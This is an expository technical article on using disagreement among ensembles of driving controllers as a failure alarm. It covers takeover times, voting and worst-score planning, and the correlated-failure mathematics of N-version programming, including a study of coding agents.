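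Hoel and colleagues' *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) reports how often a truck collided or failed to cross a busy junction in time. The crossing cars drove at up to 15 metres per second in training and up to 25 in the tests. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions became much more common as the cars got faster. With a strict limit, collisions fell almost to zero, but the truck more often failed to cross within the 100 seconds allowed. Completed crossings matter as much as collisions because a truck can avoid crashing in the junction by never entering it. Ensembles with too few members, or whose fixed prior networks had too little weight, were worse at identifying the faster cars as unfamiliar.

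Disagreement was useful even in familiar traffic. In this version, each member also estimated how much the outcome could vary by chance, for example because a hidden car might appear. With a moderate limit on this predicted variation, the truck collided in 0.3 percent of the test runs and took an average of 47 seconds to cross. Adding a limit on disagreement eliminated the remaining collisions and increased the average crossing time by less than two seconds. Tightening the limit on predicted variation instead also eliminated them, but raised the average crossing time to 71 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that disagreement identifies dangerous situations that occur only rarely in training.

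In both studies, the simulator gave the controller an accurate list of the other vehicles within sensor range, except those hidden from view in the junction tests. Real controllers can also fail by misreading an image, which neither study tested.

### Current driving models

Newer planners drive in simulated cities with traffic lights and other road users, where failures are harder to predict. EnDfuser, the planner in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, combines camera and lidar data and turns random noise into a planned path in two steps. It generates 128 candidate paths for the next two seconds from 128 different noise samples, with little extra computation. As with dropout, all the paths come from one trained network. The uncertainty score is the variance of the speeds these paths imply.

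The developers examined the 100 most uncertain scenes from one run through 36 simulated routes. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users. Only 7 scenes involved a collision and another 9 some other unsafe behaviour; the other 84 showed no visible failure. The routes averaged 1.5 kilometres and the planner had 1.1 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, which implies more than 50 collisions in a typical run, so the 100 scenes probably included only about one in eight of the collisions. The developers acknowledge that the planner fails to flag some dangerous situations, possibly because the training data cover them from one side only.

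They also added a rule that makes the car brake when the variance exceeds a threshold. On a benchmark with unfamiliar towns, the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other violations, rose from 76.4 to 78.1. This gain is small compared with the score's standard deviation of four to five points across evaluations. On the 36 longer routes, which have denser traffic, vehicle collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the driving score did not improve because more runs exceeded the time limit.

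The developers report that the variance exceeded the threshold in fewer than 0.001 percent of roughly 700,000 frames on those routes. That would be fewer than seven frames, far too few to prevent several collisions, so either the percentage is a misprint or the fall in collisions is chance. As a useful check, they also tested slowing the car by a fixed amount regardless of uncertainty. This raised the score on the first benchmark about as much as the braking rule did, but caused more timeouts.

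Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, tested failure warnings on three widely used research planners, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. Their monitor uses a planner's internal data about other road users, the map and the car's intended motion, rather than an ensemble. It learns from recorded failures which patterns precede a collision, a traffic-rule violation or a departure from the route. They compared it with several other methods, including one that measures how much a planner's recent plans and commands change from moment to moment, which is a kind of disagreement between one controller's successive outputs.

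In predicting failures within two seconds, the SRP monitor had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.87, and the measure of changing plans had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.81. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in at most 5 percent of normal frames, the SRP monitor warned of 50 percent of DriveTransformer's failures, 73 percent of UniAD's and 71 percent of VAD's. The measure of changing plans warned of 51, 57 and 72 percent, respectively. These results suggest that the near-perfect recall on an empty track is a poor predictor of how well a monitor can perform in traffic, though they do not show how an ensemble of such planners would perform.

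Liang and colleagues chose those thresholds on the test routes. When they instead set the thresholds on separate routes and kept them fixed, the gap widened for DriveTransformer. The measure of changing plans warned of 60 percent of failures, while the SRP monitor warned of 44 percent and raised slightly more false alarms. For UniAD and VAD, the SRP monitor warned of more failures than the measure of changing plans.

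### A protocol for testing an alarm

To test a disagreement alarm fairly, engineers train the controllers on one set of routes, set the alarm's threshold on a second and measure the results on a third, without adjusting anything afterwards. Liang and colleagues split their 220 routes this way, using 132 for training and 44 for each of the other two steps. The test routes should include conditions missing from the first two sets, such as a new city or snow, and engineers should report the results for those conditions separately.

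Engineers also have to define failure by what the car does, such as colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. Distance from a human driver's path is easier to measure but can be misleading. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares one planner's paths with a human driver's in simulated scenes. The typical distance between them was 1.2 metres in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in runs that the planner completed. The colliding runs would therefore have scored better on a test that measured failure by this distance.

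Each failure should count once, however many frames precede it. Liang and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm in only 30 percent of the frames shortly before DriveTransformer's failures, but it warned at least once before 50 percent of the failures. The second figure is the one that matters to a driver. Engineers should likewise merge consecutive alarms into one warning and report false warnings per hour of driving.

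An alarm counts as a success only if it begins early enough for the car or driver to respond. An average warning time can obscure how many failures the monitor missed. For DriveTransformer, the SRP monitor's average was 0.7 seconds with misses counted as zero, so the failures it detected averaged about 1.4 seconds of warning. It is clearer to report the share of failures with at least one, two and three seconds of warning, and to choose the required time before the test, based on the car's speed and braking distance.

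The alarm should not affect the driving during the test, because if a response to the alarm prevents a failure, engineers can't observe whether the alarm was right. In a simulator, they can run each route once with the alarm disconnected and again with it active. On real roads, a safety driver has to intervene. Engineers can then rebuild the scene in a simulator to estimate whether the car would have crashed without the intervention, but the estimate depends on the simulation's accuracy.

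The number of failures limits how exact the result can be. A bound that Michelmore and colleagues used for their simulations gives the number of independent trials n needed to estimate a proportion within a margin θ, with a probability γ of missing that margin:

n > ln(2/γ) / 2θ²

Engineers need 738 failures to estimate recall within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Grewal and colleagues' study had 265, which gives a margin of about eight points overall and a wider one for each of the three sets of drives. Failures on the same stretch of road are not independent, so the real margins are wider still. Engineers should also record how many of the missed failures had almost no disagreement beforehand, since a lower threshold would not catch those.

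Finally, the ensemble has to catch more failures than simpler alarms do with the same number of false warnings. These include alarms at random moments, a rule based on speed and route instructions, and a measure of how much one controller's plans change over time. Advani and colleagues tried to predict when VAD's planned direction would differ from an expert's by more than ten degrees. The route instruction alone, such as "turn left", had an AUC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, all their monitors performed close to chance. If an ensemble loses its advantage when engineers compare turns only with other turns, its alarm is mostly detecting turns.

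## Deciding what the car does when its controllers disagree

When the disagreement score passes the threshold, the car can warn a person, slow down, choose a more cautious plan, switch controllers, stop, or just save the scene for training. The response determines how early the alarm has to come and how many false alarms are tolerable.

| Response | Time before it helps | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
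| Save the scene | Until the next retraining | Does nothing for the current drive |
| Slow down | Under a second to begin | Traffic behind; a wrong path stays wrong |
| Choose a cautious plan | One planning cycle | Every available plan may be bad |
| Switch controllers | One planning cycle | The backup may be the one in error |
| Stop | About 6 seconds from 90 km/h, braking moderately | The car may block a live lane |
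| Warn a person | About 7 seconds on average | The driver may be too slow or ignore the warning |

### Warning a person

Drivers vary widely in how fast they respond to a request to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject, and measures response time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases that it cites, the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Some drivers need far longer than the average, so a time limit based on it would be too short for them.

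Drivers still need time to regain control of the car after they first touch the controls. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* divides 540 takeovers into two stages. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press the takeover button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest needed 21.2 seconds for the second stage alone. Together, the stages averaged seven seconds, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 175 metres.

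Few of the alarms tested so far come that early. Even three seconds ahead, the ensembles on the simulated track missed some failures, and the SRP monitor warned of DriveTransformer's failures less than three seconds ahead on average. A few seconds' warning may help a driver who is already watching the road, but the car has to act on its own in the meantime.

Studies in the review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint suggest giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* reports that drivers with less time react faster but operate the car more abruptly and take over less well. If the car asks very early, drivers may see no problem yet, assume the request is a false alarm and decide not to respond.

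Real false alarms presumably have the same effect, and it grows with each repetition. If one warning in a hundred precedes a failure, and warnings are independent, a driver who receives a hundred warnings has a 37 percent chance of seeing no real failure. Someone who has looked up a hundred times and found nothing has good reason to look less carefully the next time. Engineers can limit this effect by using a low threshold for mild responses, such as easing off the throttle, and a higher one for warnings that interrupt the driver.

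Drivers can also become less attentive when a disagreement alarm stays silent. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, describe a crash in December 2022 in which a car with driver assistance active approached roadworks marked by cones and signs. The car gave no warning, braked and steered only at the last moment, and hit a works vehicle. They attribute the crash partly to the driver's over-reliance on the system. A driver who trusts a disagreement alarm could likewise come to treat its silence as proof of safety, which is dangerous if all the controllers have misread the same cones.

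They also tested two driver-assistance cars on a closed track with sharp curves and stationary obstacles. Neither car asked the driver to take over, so the researchers counted ordinary warnings as takeover requests. They concluded that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds when they have to control speed and 1.87 seconds when they have to steer. These are probably underestimates for the public, since the two drivers were young, experienced and briefed on the tests.

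### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down helps with any kind of disagreement because it gives the controllers and the driver more time. An obstacle 100 metres ahead is 3.3 seconds away at 30 metres per second and 5 seconds away at 20. The lower speed also cuts the braking distance from 113 to 50 metres, at a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. But slowing does not correct the path, so a car following old lane markings into roadworks will still enter the roadworks, at two thirds of its normal speed. Slowing on a motorway may also surprise the drivers behind.

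Stopping is the usual last resort. UN rules for automated lane keeping require the system to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Driverless cars need a fallback that does not depend on a driver. Asking may be pointless even when a driver is present. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two studies that found drivers sometimes had almost no chance of regaining stable control and recommended stopping the car without asking them.

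A safe stop still depends on a controller that can interpret the road correctly. Pulling onto the shoulder is a good default, but not where roadworks have turned the shoulder into a travel lane. False alarms are also much worse when the car stops than when it only slows. Even at one false alarm every 28 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 360 needless stops daily.

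### Why averages and votes can choose badly

To keep driving, the car has to combine the controllers' outputs into one. Averaging the paths can produce a path that no controller proposed, like the one that led into the van. A single bad output can also skew the average, as when steering angles of 0, 0 and 30 degrees average to 10. The median, 0 in this example, avoids that problem but is still wrong when most of the controllers make the same error.

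With voting, the car always follows a path that some controller proposed. Voting works well for redundant flight computers, because healthy copies give identical answers. Steering angles rarely match exactly, so engineers have to set a tolerance for counting two angles as agreeing. If the tolerance is four degrees and three controllers steer 0, 3 and 6 degrees, the first two form a majority and so do the last two, and the rule doesn't determine which to follow. Controllers that choose safe paths can also split the vote. Suppose two of five controllers follow the old paint, one follows the cones, one changes lanes early and one stops. Three of the five would keep the car safe, but the car follows the old paint because that path has the most votes.

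A majority is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose three controllers choose between two options, and each independently errs with probability p. The probability that exactly one errs is 3p(1 − p)², and the probability that exactly two err is 3p²(1 − p). Given a two-to-one split, the majority is therefore right with probability

3p(1 − p)² / [3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p)] = 1 − p

The majority in a split vote is as likely to be right as a single controller. If each controller errs in 10 percent of scenes of a given kind, the majority in a split vote is right 90 percent of the time. In a harder kind of scene, where each errs 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 40 percent of the time, and a disagreement alarm should pick out these harder scenes.

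When two controllers disagree, there is no majority to follow. The car could always trust the one with the better record, but how well that works depends on how much their errors overlap. Take the earlier pair, in which A errs in 50 of 1,000 scenes and B in 30. If they never err together, they disagree in 80 scenes, and B is wrong in 30 of them. If B errs only where A makes the same error, they disagree in 20 scenes, and B is right in all of them. The car can't tell from the outputs which case applies, so any commercial design that arbitrates between two systems needs further evidence, such as an independent check for obstacles on each path.

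### Robust imitative planning

Filos and colleagues avoid voting by having every member score the same plans. In their method, robust imitative planning, each member learns from its own resampled set of expert drives to assign a probability to any path in a given scene. On the road, the planner starts with a candidate path and calculates every member's log probability for it. It keeps the lowest of these scores and adds a term that rewards ending near the goal set by the navigation system. Then it adjusts the path slightly in the direction that raises the total, and repeats this until it settles on a path for the low-level controller to follow. In symbols, the chosen path is the y that maximises

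minₖ log q(y | x; θₖ) + log p(G | y)

where x is the scene, θₖ are the parameters of member k and G is the goal. A second variant replaces the lowest score with the average.

This invented example has three plans for the roadworks and no goal term. Each score is a natural logarithm, so a plan with a score of −12 is about 22,000 times less probable than one with a score of −2.

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Worst |
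|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the old paint | −2 | −12 | −9 | −7.7 | −12 |
| Swerve onto the verge | −14 | −2 | −10 | −8.7 | −14 |
| Follow the cones slowly | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | −5 |

Member 1 scores following the paint highest, member 2 the verge and member 3 the cones, so a vote is tied. If the car instead compares the lowest score each plan receives from any member, it follows the cones, whose lowest score of −5 is better than that of either other plan. It does so even though the other two members each score a disastrous plan highest. Averaging the members' scores leads to the same choice.

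Small changes in the scores can make the two variants choose differently. If member 2 scores the paint −1 instead of −12, two members now prefer the paint and its average rises to −4, slightly better than the cones' average. Averaging and voting would both choose the paint, but the worst-score rule would still choose the cones because member 3 gives the paint −9. The worst-score rule's caution can also backfire. If member 3 scores the cones −13 in the original table, their worst score falls below the paint's −12 and the car follows the paint, while averaging would still choose the cones. Filos and colleagues mention softer rules that use more than the single lowest score, which would give one badly trained member less influence. None of these rules helps if every member gives the paint −1.

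Choosing a plan this way also affects whether the alarm goes off. The variance of the members' scores is 17.6 for the paint but only 0.2 for the cones. An alarm that checks only the chosen plan doesn't go off, even though the members disagree widely about the alternatives. That is correct in this example, since all the members find the chosen plan plausible.

The time needed to choose a path is a practical limit. Choosing from a fixed library of 64 typical paths took about a twentieth of the time and worked as well in familiar scenes, but the library was not useful in unfamiliar ones.

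### How well it drives in unfamiliar places

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL to test the method. All controllers learned from a simulator's autopilot in one town, then drove in places with features the town lacked. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the destination without a collision or traffic violation.

| Task | Runs | One model | Best score | Average score | Worst score |
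|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | 40 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 84.3 | 87.1 |
| Busy town | 110 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 |

The "best score" column shows a deliberately optimistic variant, which chooses the plan with the highest score from any single member. It succeeded in only 3 of 50 runs on roundabouts, so an ensemble doesn't help if the car follows whichever member gives the highest score.

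Using the worst score instead of the average made less difference. On hills, the averaging variant succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 35 for the worst-score variant. On roundabouts, the worst-score variant succeeded in 21 runs, compared with 19 for averaging. Each variant did better on two of the four tasks, mostly by small margins. The evidence is therefore stronger for letting all members score a plan than for relying on the lowest score.

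Both variants failed on most roundabout runs. The training town had no roundabouts, and the rule picks the highest-ranked plan even when every plan scores badly. A car needs to recognise such scenes and respond to them in some other way.

Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and measured the uncertainty four seconds before each one. They found that the variance of the ensemble's scores was a useful indicator of the coming crash, but the path probability from a single model was not. They don't report a recall or false-alarm rate, so the test doesn't show how often the same variance would stop a car that was driving well. Four seconds is enough time for the car to brake, but the average handover takes seven.

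### Asking an expert and keeping the answer

AdaRIP, the adaptive version of the method, requests an expert's help when the variance for the chosen plan exceeds a threshold. The car follows the path the expert supplies, and the system uses that example to update its members during the drive. On the CARNOVEL tasks that were hardest for the ordinary variants, success rose with the number of expert demonstrations.

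In these tests the expert was the simulator's autopilot, so the results don't account for the time a distracted human driver would need to look back at the road. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that updating during the drive can make a network lose earlier skills and may need many examples. Each update also changes the members, while the alarm threshold was set for their earlier versions. If all members learn from the same mistaken demonstration, they may agree on the mistake the next time.

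Experts can also supervise a controller throughout its training. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, extend the DAgger method, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. Their learner is an ensemble, and it may act only if

variance of the members' actions ≤ χ

and

squared distance between their mean action and the expert's action ≤ τ

where χ and τ are thresholds set by the engineers. Otherwise the expert acts. After each round, the members train again on all the expert's answers so far.

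The researchers tested the two conditions separately on balancing a simulated pendulum. The limit on variance let the ensemble of ten networks act mainly near situations from its training data. The limit on distance from the expert also let it act in scattered, often dangerous situations where its action matched the expert's by chance. In a test with a running robot, the variance limit produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training. Using both conditions was safest, because the networks can agree on a wrong action, and only a comparison with the expert's action reveals the error.

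Neither test involved driving. The variance limit also assumes that unfamiliar situations are dangerous and familiar ones mostly safe. Menda and colleagues point out that this assumption fails where an expert must often pass close to danger. Squeezing past parked cars is one example. The method is also demanding for the expert, who must provide an action at every time step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) explains. After training, there is no expert action to compare with, so only the variance limit remains.

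If no expert is available in time, the car can save the scene for someone to label later. A modest alarm is good enough for this, because false alarms only use up storage and labelling time. The alarm from the earlier example, with a precision of 16 percent when 2 percent of windows precede a failure, would collect eight times as many failures per saved window as random selection. But it would save few scenes in which all the controllers make the same mistake, so retraining on the saved scenes would do little to correct such mistakes.

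### Training a controller to avoid disagreement

Disagreement-regularised imitation learning uses disagreement as a penalty during training. Engineers first train an ensemble to copy an expert. A separate learner then drives in a simulator and receives a reward of +1 when the ensemble's disagreement is low and −1 when it is high. It also keeps training on the expert's recordings. This is meant to teach the learner to steer back to situations the recordings cover, without needing new answers from the expert.

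Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, tested this on CarRacing, a top-down video game in which a car earns points for covering a randomly generated, otherwise empty track. An average score of 900 counts as solving the game. They set the threshold at the 98th percentile of disagreement scores on the expert's data and used experts and learners with Gaussian and Beta action distributions.

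With one recorded drive from the expert, the method raised the best average score by 61 percent with one type of expert, from 216 to 348, and by 112 percent with the other, from 161 to 341. Both scores were still far below 900. With 20 recorded drives, the best averages changed from 758 to 802 and from 794 to 738, so the method was no longer clearly better than plain imitation.

All of these figures come from the point in training when the learner's game score peaked. By the end of training, the learner that had reached 802 averaged 218, and every version finished between 39 and 267. Finding the peak requires the true game score, which the method is supposed to work without. Each version was also trained only once, so luck may explain some of the differences.

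The reward was part of the problem. For learners whose actions always stayed within the permitted range, disagreement often remained below the threshold even when the car was doing badly or had left the track. The reward was then +1 almost all the time, so the learner had no incentive to return to the track.

The formula for disagreement may have contributed to this. The researchers calculate it as

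u = aᵀΣa

where a is the learner's action (steering and throttle or brake) and Σ describes how the ensemble's actions vary. A small action gives a small u whatever the ensemble does, and an action of zero gives exactly zero. A car that coasts straight ahead would therefore earn the full reward even if the members disagreed completely about where to go. Larger ensembles and wider networks did not prevent the decline.

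### Switching to a simpler predictor

Engineers can decide in advance which controller to use in unfamiliar scenes, since disagreement between two controllers does not show which one to trust. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, tried this with systems that predict the movements of other vehicles. Their main predictor is a network trained on recorded traffic. The backup plans a path for each driver on the assumption that drivers try to make progress, keep to their lane and avoid collisions. The network is more accurate in familiar traffic, but its errors grow much more than the backup's in unfamiliar traffic.

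One switch uses the disagreement among five copies of the network, each trained from different starting values. If the variance of their predicted end positions exceeds a threshold, the car uses the backup. Another switch uses a classifier, a separate network trained to recognise bad predictions. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths.

| Test | Network only | Backup only | Switch on disagreement | Switch on classifier |
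|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar exits | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| New exits from a roundabout | 2.96 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.68 |
| New maps | 1.69 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Noisy position data | 7.09 | 1.04 | 2.27 | 1.06 |

Switching to the backup when the five copies disagreed removed most of the network's extra error in unfamiliar conditions while keeping nearly all of its accuracy in familiar ones. But on the new exits and the noisy data, always using the backup would have been better, because the copies often agreed on a wrong prediction. The classifier did better than disagreement in all three unfamiliar tests. It had learned to detect signs of failure, such as a predicted path that leaves the road, which are visible even when all the copies agree.

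Sun and colleagues also tried watching the other vehicle first and switching if the prediction was wrong. Waiting 30 time steps always led to the correct choice, but that is the full length of the prediction, so the choice came too late to be useful for planning. When they waited only five steps, the errors in the unfamiliar tests were between 0.82 and 1.52 metres, lower in every case than when they switched based on disagreement. They used the simplest kind of ensemble and found the results very sensitive to how they measured disagreement, so a more varied ensemble might do better.

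### Keeping a longer distance

The car can also respond to uncertainty continuously, without an alarm. Li, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties*, do this for cruise control. Six networks of different designs estimate the distance to the car ahead from two camera images, and each also predicts its own margin of error. The system combines the predicted noise and the disagreement into one standard deviation, σ. It then plans its acceleration so that the expected gap satisfies

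expected gap ≥ minimum gap + zσ

where z depends on how much risk the engineers accept. In their tests the minimum gap was 15 metres and the accepted risk of falling below it one second ahead was 20 percent, which makes z 0.84. With a σ of 1 metre, the car needs an expected gap of 15.8 metres. With a σ of 5 metres, it needs 19.2.

The accepted risk rose to 40 percent for two seconds ahead and 60 percent for three. Above 50 percent, z is negative, so a larger σ reduces the required gap three seconds ahead. The planner recalculates every half second and applies the stricter limits as each moment gets closer, but a designer who wants caution at every step should keep the accepted risk below 50 percent.

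In 56 simulated tests with speeds taken from German motorway traffic, the car started 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, driving 5 metres per second faster, and restored a safe gap within four seconds. The networks had trained only in clear weather behind one model of saloon car. When the researchers replaced the saloon with a fire engine and added heavy rain, σ grew and the car behind slowed below its set speed. They demonstrated this only once and did not compare the method with keeping a longer gap at all times.

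Because the response is gradual, a false increase in σ adds only a few metres to the following distance. An error that the networks share is still dangerous. For example, networks trained behind cars of one size could learn to judge distance by apparent size, and all six would then place a motorcycle further away than it is. If their estimates were also similar, σ would not rise and the car would follow the motorcycle too closely.

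## Estimating how often all controllers fail together

Disagreement triggers every response described so far, so none occurs when all the controllers make the same mistake, such as six networks all judging a motorcycle to be farther away than it is. How often this happens depends on how strongly the controllers' failures are correlated. Software engineers studied the same question in the 1980s, when separate teams were writing duplicate programs for aircraft and railway signals, and their mathematics applies to driving controllers almost unchanged.

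### Failing together and failing alike

Two controllers can both fail in a scene and still disagree. Suppose the only safe path through the roadworks requires steering eight degrees left. If one controller steers straight and the other steers 16 degrees left, both leave the path, but their disagreement sets off the alarm. If both follow the old lane markings, they leave the path together without setting it off. The rate at which all controllers fail is therefore an upper limit on the rate at which they all fail without setting off the alarm. It is also easier to measure, because engineers only have to record which controllers failed in each scene.

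The silent rate comes closest to this limit when controllers can be wrong in only a few ways. A controller can misjudge a bend by any number of degrees, so two unrelated errors rarely match. But controllers that overlook a pedestrian all drive on as if the road were empty, so their errors match. The two photograph networks gave the same wrong label to 10.7 percent of the images, even though they had many labels to choose from.

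Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, count errors as failures of the whole system whether they match or differ. They were considering critical functions and assumed that nothing could take over once most of the programs had failed. A car that can stop safely gains much more than such a system would from detecting that its controllers disagree, even if all of them are wrong.

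### The arithmetic for two controllers

Suppose two controllers each fail in a share p of all scenes. Record a failure as 1 and a success as 0, so that each controller's record has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two records is P(both fail) − p². The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by p(1 − p), which gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

The approximation works when p is small. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, use the same formula for networks that interpret camera images. With p = 0.001 it gives these results:

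| Error correlation | Joint failures per million scenes | Share of one controller's failures that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 60% |

Dividing the formula by p shows that when one controller fails, the other also fails with a probability of about ρ + p. For good controllers p is tiny, so ρ is roughly the share of failures they have in common. At a correlation of 0.6, the second controller still correctly handles 40 percent of the cases where the first one fails, which is useful. But joint failure is then only 1.7 times rarer than a single controller's failure. If the controllers failed independently, it would be 1,000 times rarer at p = 0.001.

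The independent estimate is close only if the correlation ρ is much smaller than the failure rate p, which gets harder as controllers improve. At a correlation of 0.01, joint failures are 11 times as common as independence predicts when each controller fails once in 1,000 scenes, and about 1,000 times as common when each fails once in 100,000.

### Why separate teams fail in the same places

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why failures coincide even if the teams never communicate. Imagine a large population of teams that could build a controller to one specification. For each scene x, let θ(x) be the share of these teams whose controller fails there. Two controllers from separately chosen teams both fail in that scene with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the scenes a car meets,

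P(one fails) = average of θ

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the joint failure rate we would expect if the controllers failed independently. Since a variance is never negative, the actual rate is at least this high. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same in practically every scene, so that, for example, faded markings in fog are no harder than an empty road at noon.

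Suppose that in one percent of scenes each controller fails half the time, independently of the others, and that no controller fails in the rest. Each controller then fails in 0.5 percent of all scenes. If failures were independent across all scenes, two controllers would fail together in 25 scenes per million. In this example they fail together in 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 of scenes, or 2,500 per million, which is 100 times as many. Adding a third controller would make joint failure 200 times rarer if failures were independent across all scenes, but here it only halves the rate, to 1,250 per million. If there were some scenes in which all controllers always failed, adding controllers would not bring the rate below the frequency of those scenes.

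The error correlation in this example is 0.5, and all of it comes from mixing hard scenes with easy ones, because failures are independent among the hard scenes alone. Eckhardt and Lee therefore doubt that a single coefficient can describe how programs fail together. If a snowstorm raised the share of hard scenes from one to ten percent, the correlation would barely change, but joint failures would be ten times as common. A correlation measured during a California summer is therefore a poor basis for estimating joint failures in a Norwegian winter.

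The model assumes the teams have nothing in common except the specification and the problem. Controllers that learn from the same recordings or start from the same pretrained model share further causes of failure. The results are also averages over all possible pairs of teams, so a particular pair may do much better or worse.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) generalised the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* by letting the teams use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* gives the reasoning: a problem that is difficult for one method may be easy for another. If methods A and B have their own difficulties θ_A and θ_B, and average failure rates p_A and p_B, then

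P(both fail) = p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose low sun makes half of all camera controllers fail in one percent of scenes, and heavy rain makes half of all lidar controllers fail in a different one percent. A camera controller and a lidar controller then never fail together, whereas independent controllers sometimes would. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion with a model of redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, and calls it a theoretical possibility.

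Even a small overlap in hard scenes removes this advantage. If half of the camera's hard scenes are also hard for the lidar, joint failures are 50 times as common as independence predicts. The independent estimate is right only if one in a hundred of the camera's hard scenes is also hard for the lidar. Dense fog or unusual road layouts could easily push the overlap above that. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that diverse designs clearly bring some improvement, but that there is no agreement on how much, and that it is difficult to tell how reliable a particular system is.

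### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million more inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

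Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 700 in a million. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. One version from California failed on all 323 inputs where a version from Virginia failed, and on 613 others, giving an error correlation of 0.59.

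Some of the shared errors came from gaps in the students' knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two cases when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults affected more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual slips more easily, so the remaining faults are more often the common ones. The same could happen to driving controllers if engineers first correct the errors specific to each controller.

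The counts show how a small correlation can make the independent estimate badly wrong. When one version failed, a randomly chosen second version failed on the same input only about two percent of the time, but that was about 36 times as often as independence predicts. An alarm that compared all 27 versions would have detected every failure, because at least 19 versions were right on each input. A car is unlikely to carry 27 separately developed controllers, though, and a pair like the one from Virginia and California would have missed far more failures.

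Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of this way of writing software, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the student programmers' methods casual, the testing inadequate, and the task too small to allow much diversity. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs had lower failure rates than those the critics had published. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested independence. A NASA study with 20 versions from four universities tested independence and also rejected it. The small size of the programs remains a fair limitation, which Knight and Leveson had pointed out themselves.

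Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that joint failures with different outputs should not count, because a group of programs gives a wrong result only if their errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has to keep providing its service, and that by Joseph's standard a program would be perfectly reliable if it aborted every time. Joseph's definition is the right one for estimating how often a disagreement alarm would miss a joint failure. An estimate of how often the car loses all its working controllers should also include failures with different outputs, as Knight and Leveson's definition does.

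Neither side disputed that redundancy helps. Majority voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 700 to about 40 in a million. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million.

### The same task with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. They combined five agents, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. On a million inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

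Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can often contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. Among pairs of failing programs from the same agent, 65 percent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of pairs from different agents, so using different agents added little diversity.

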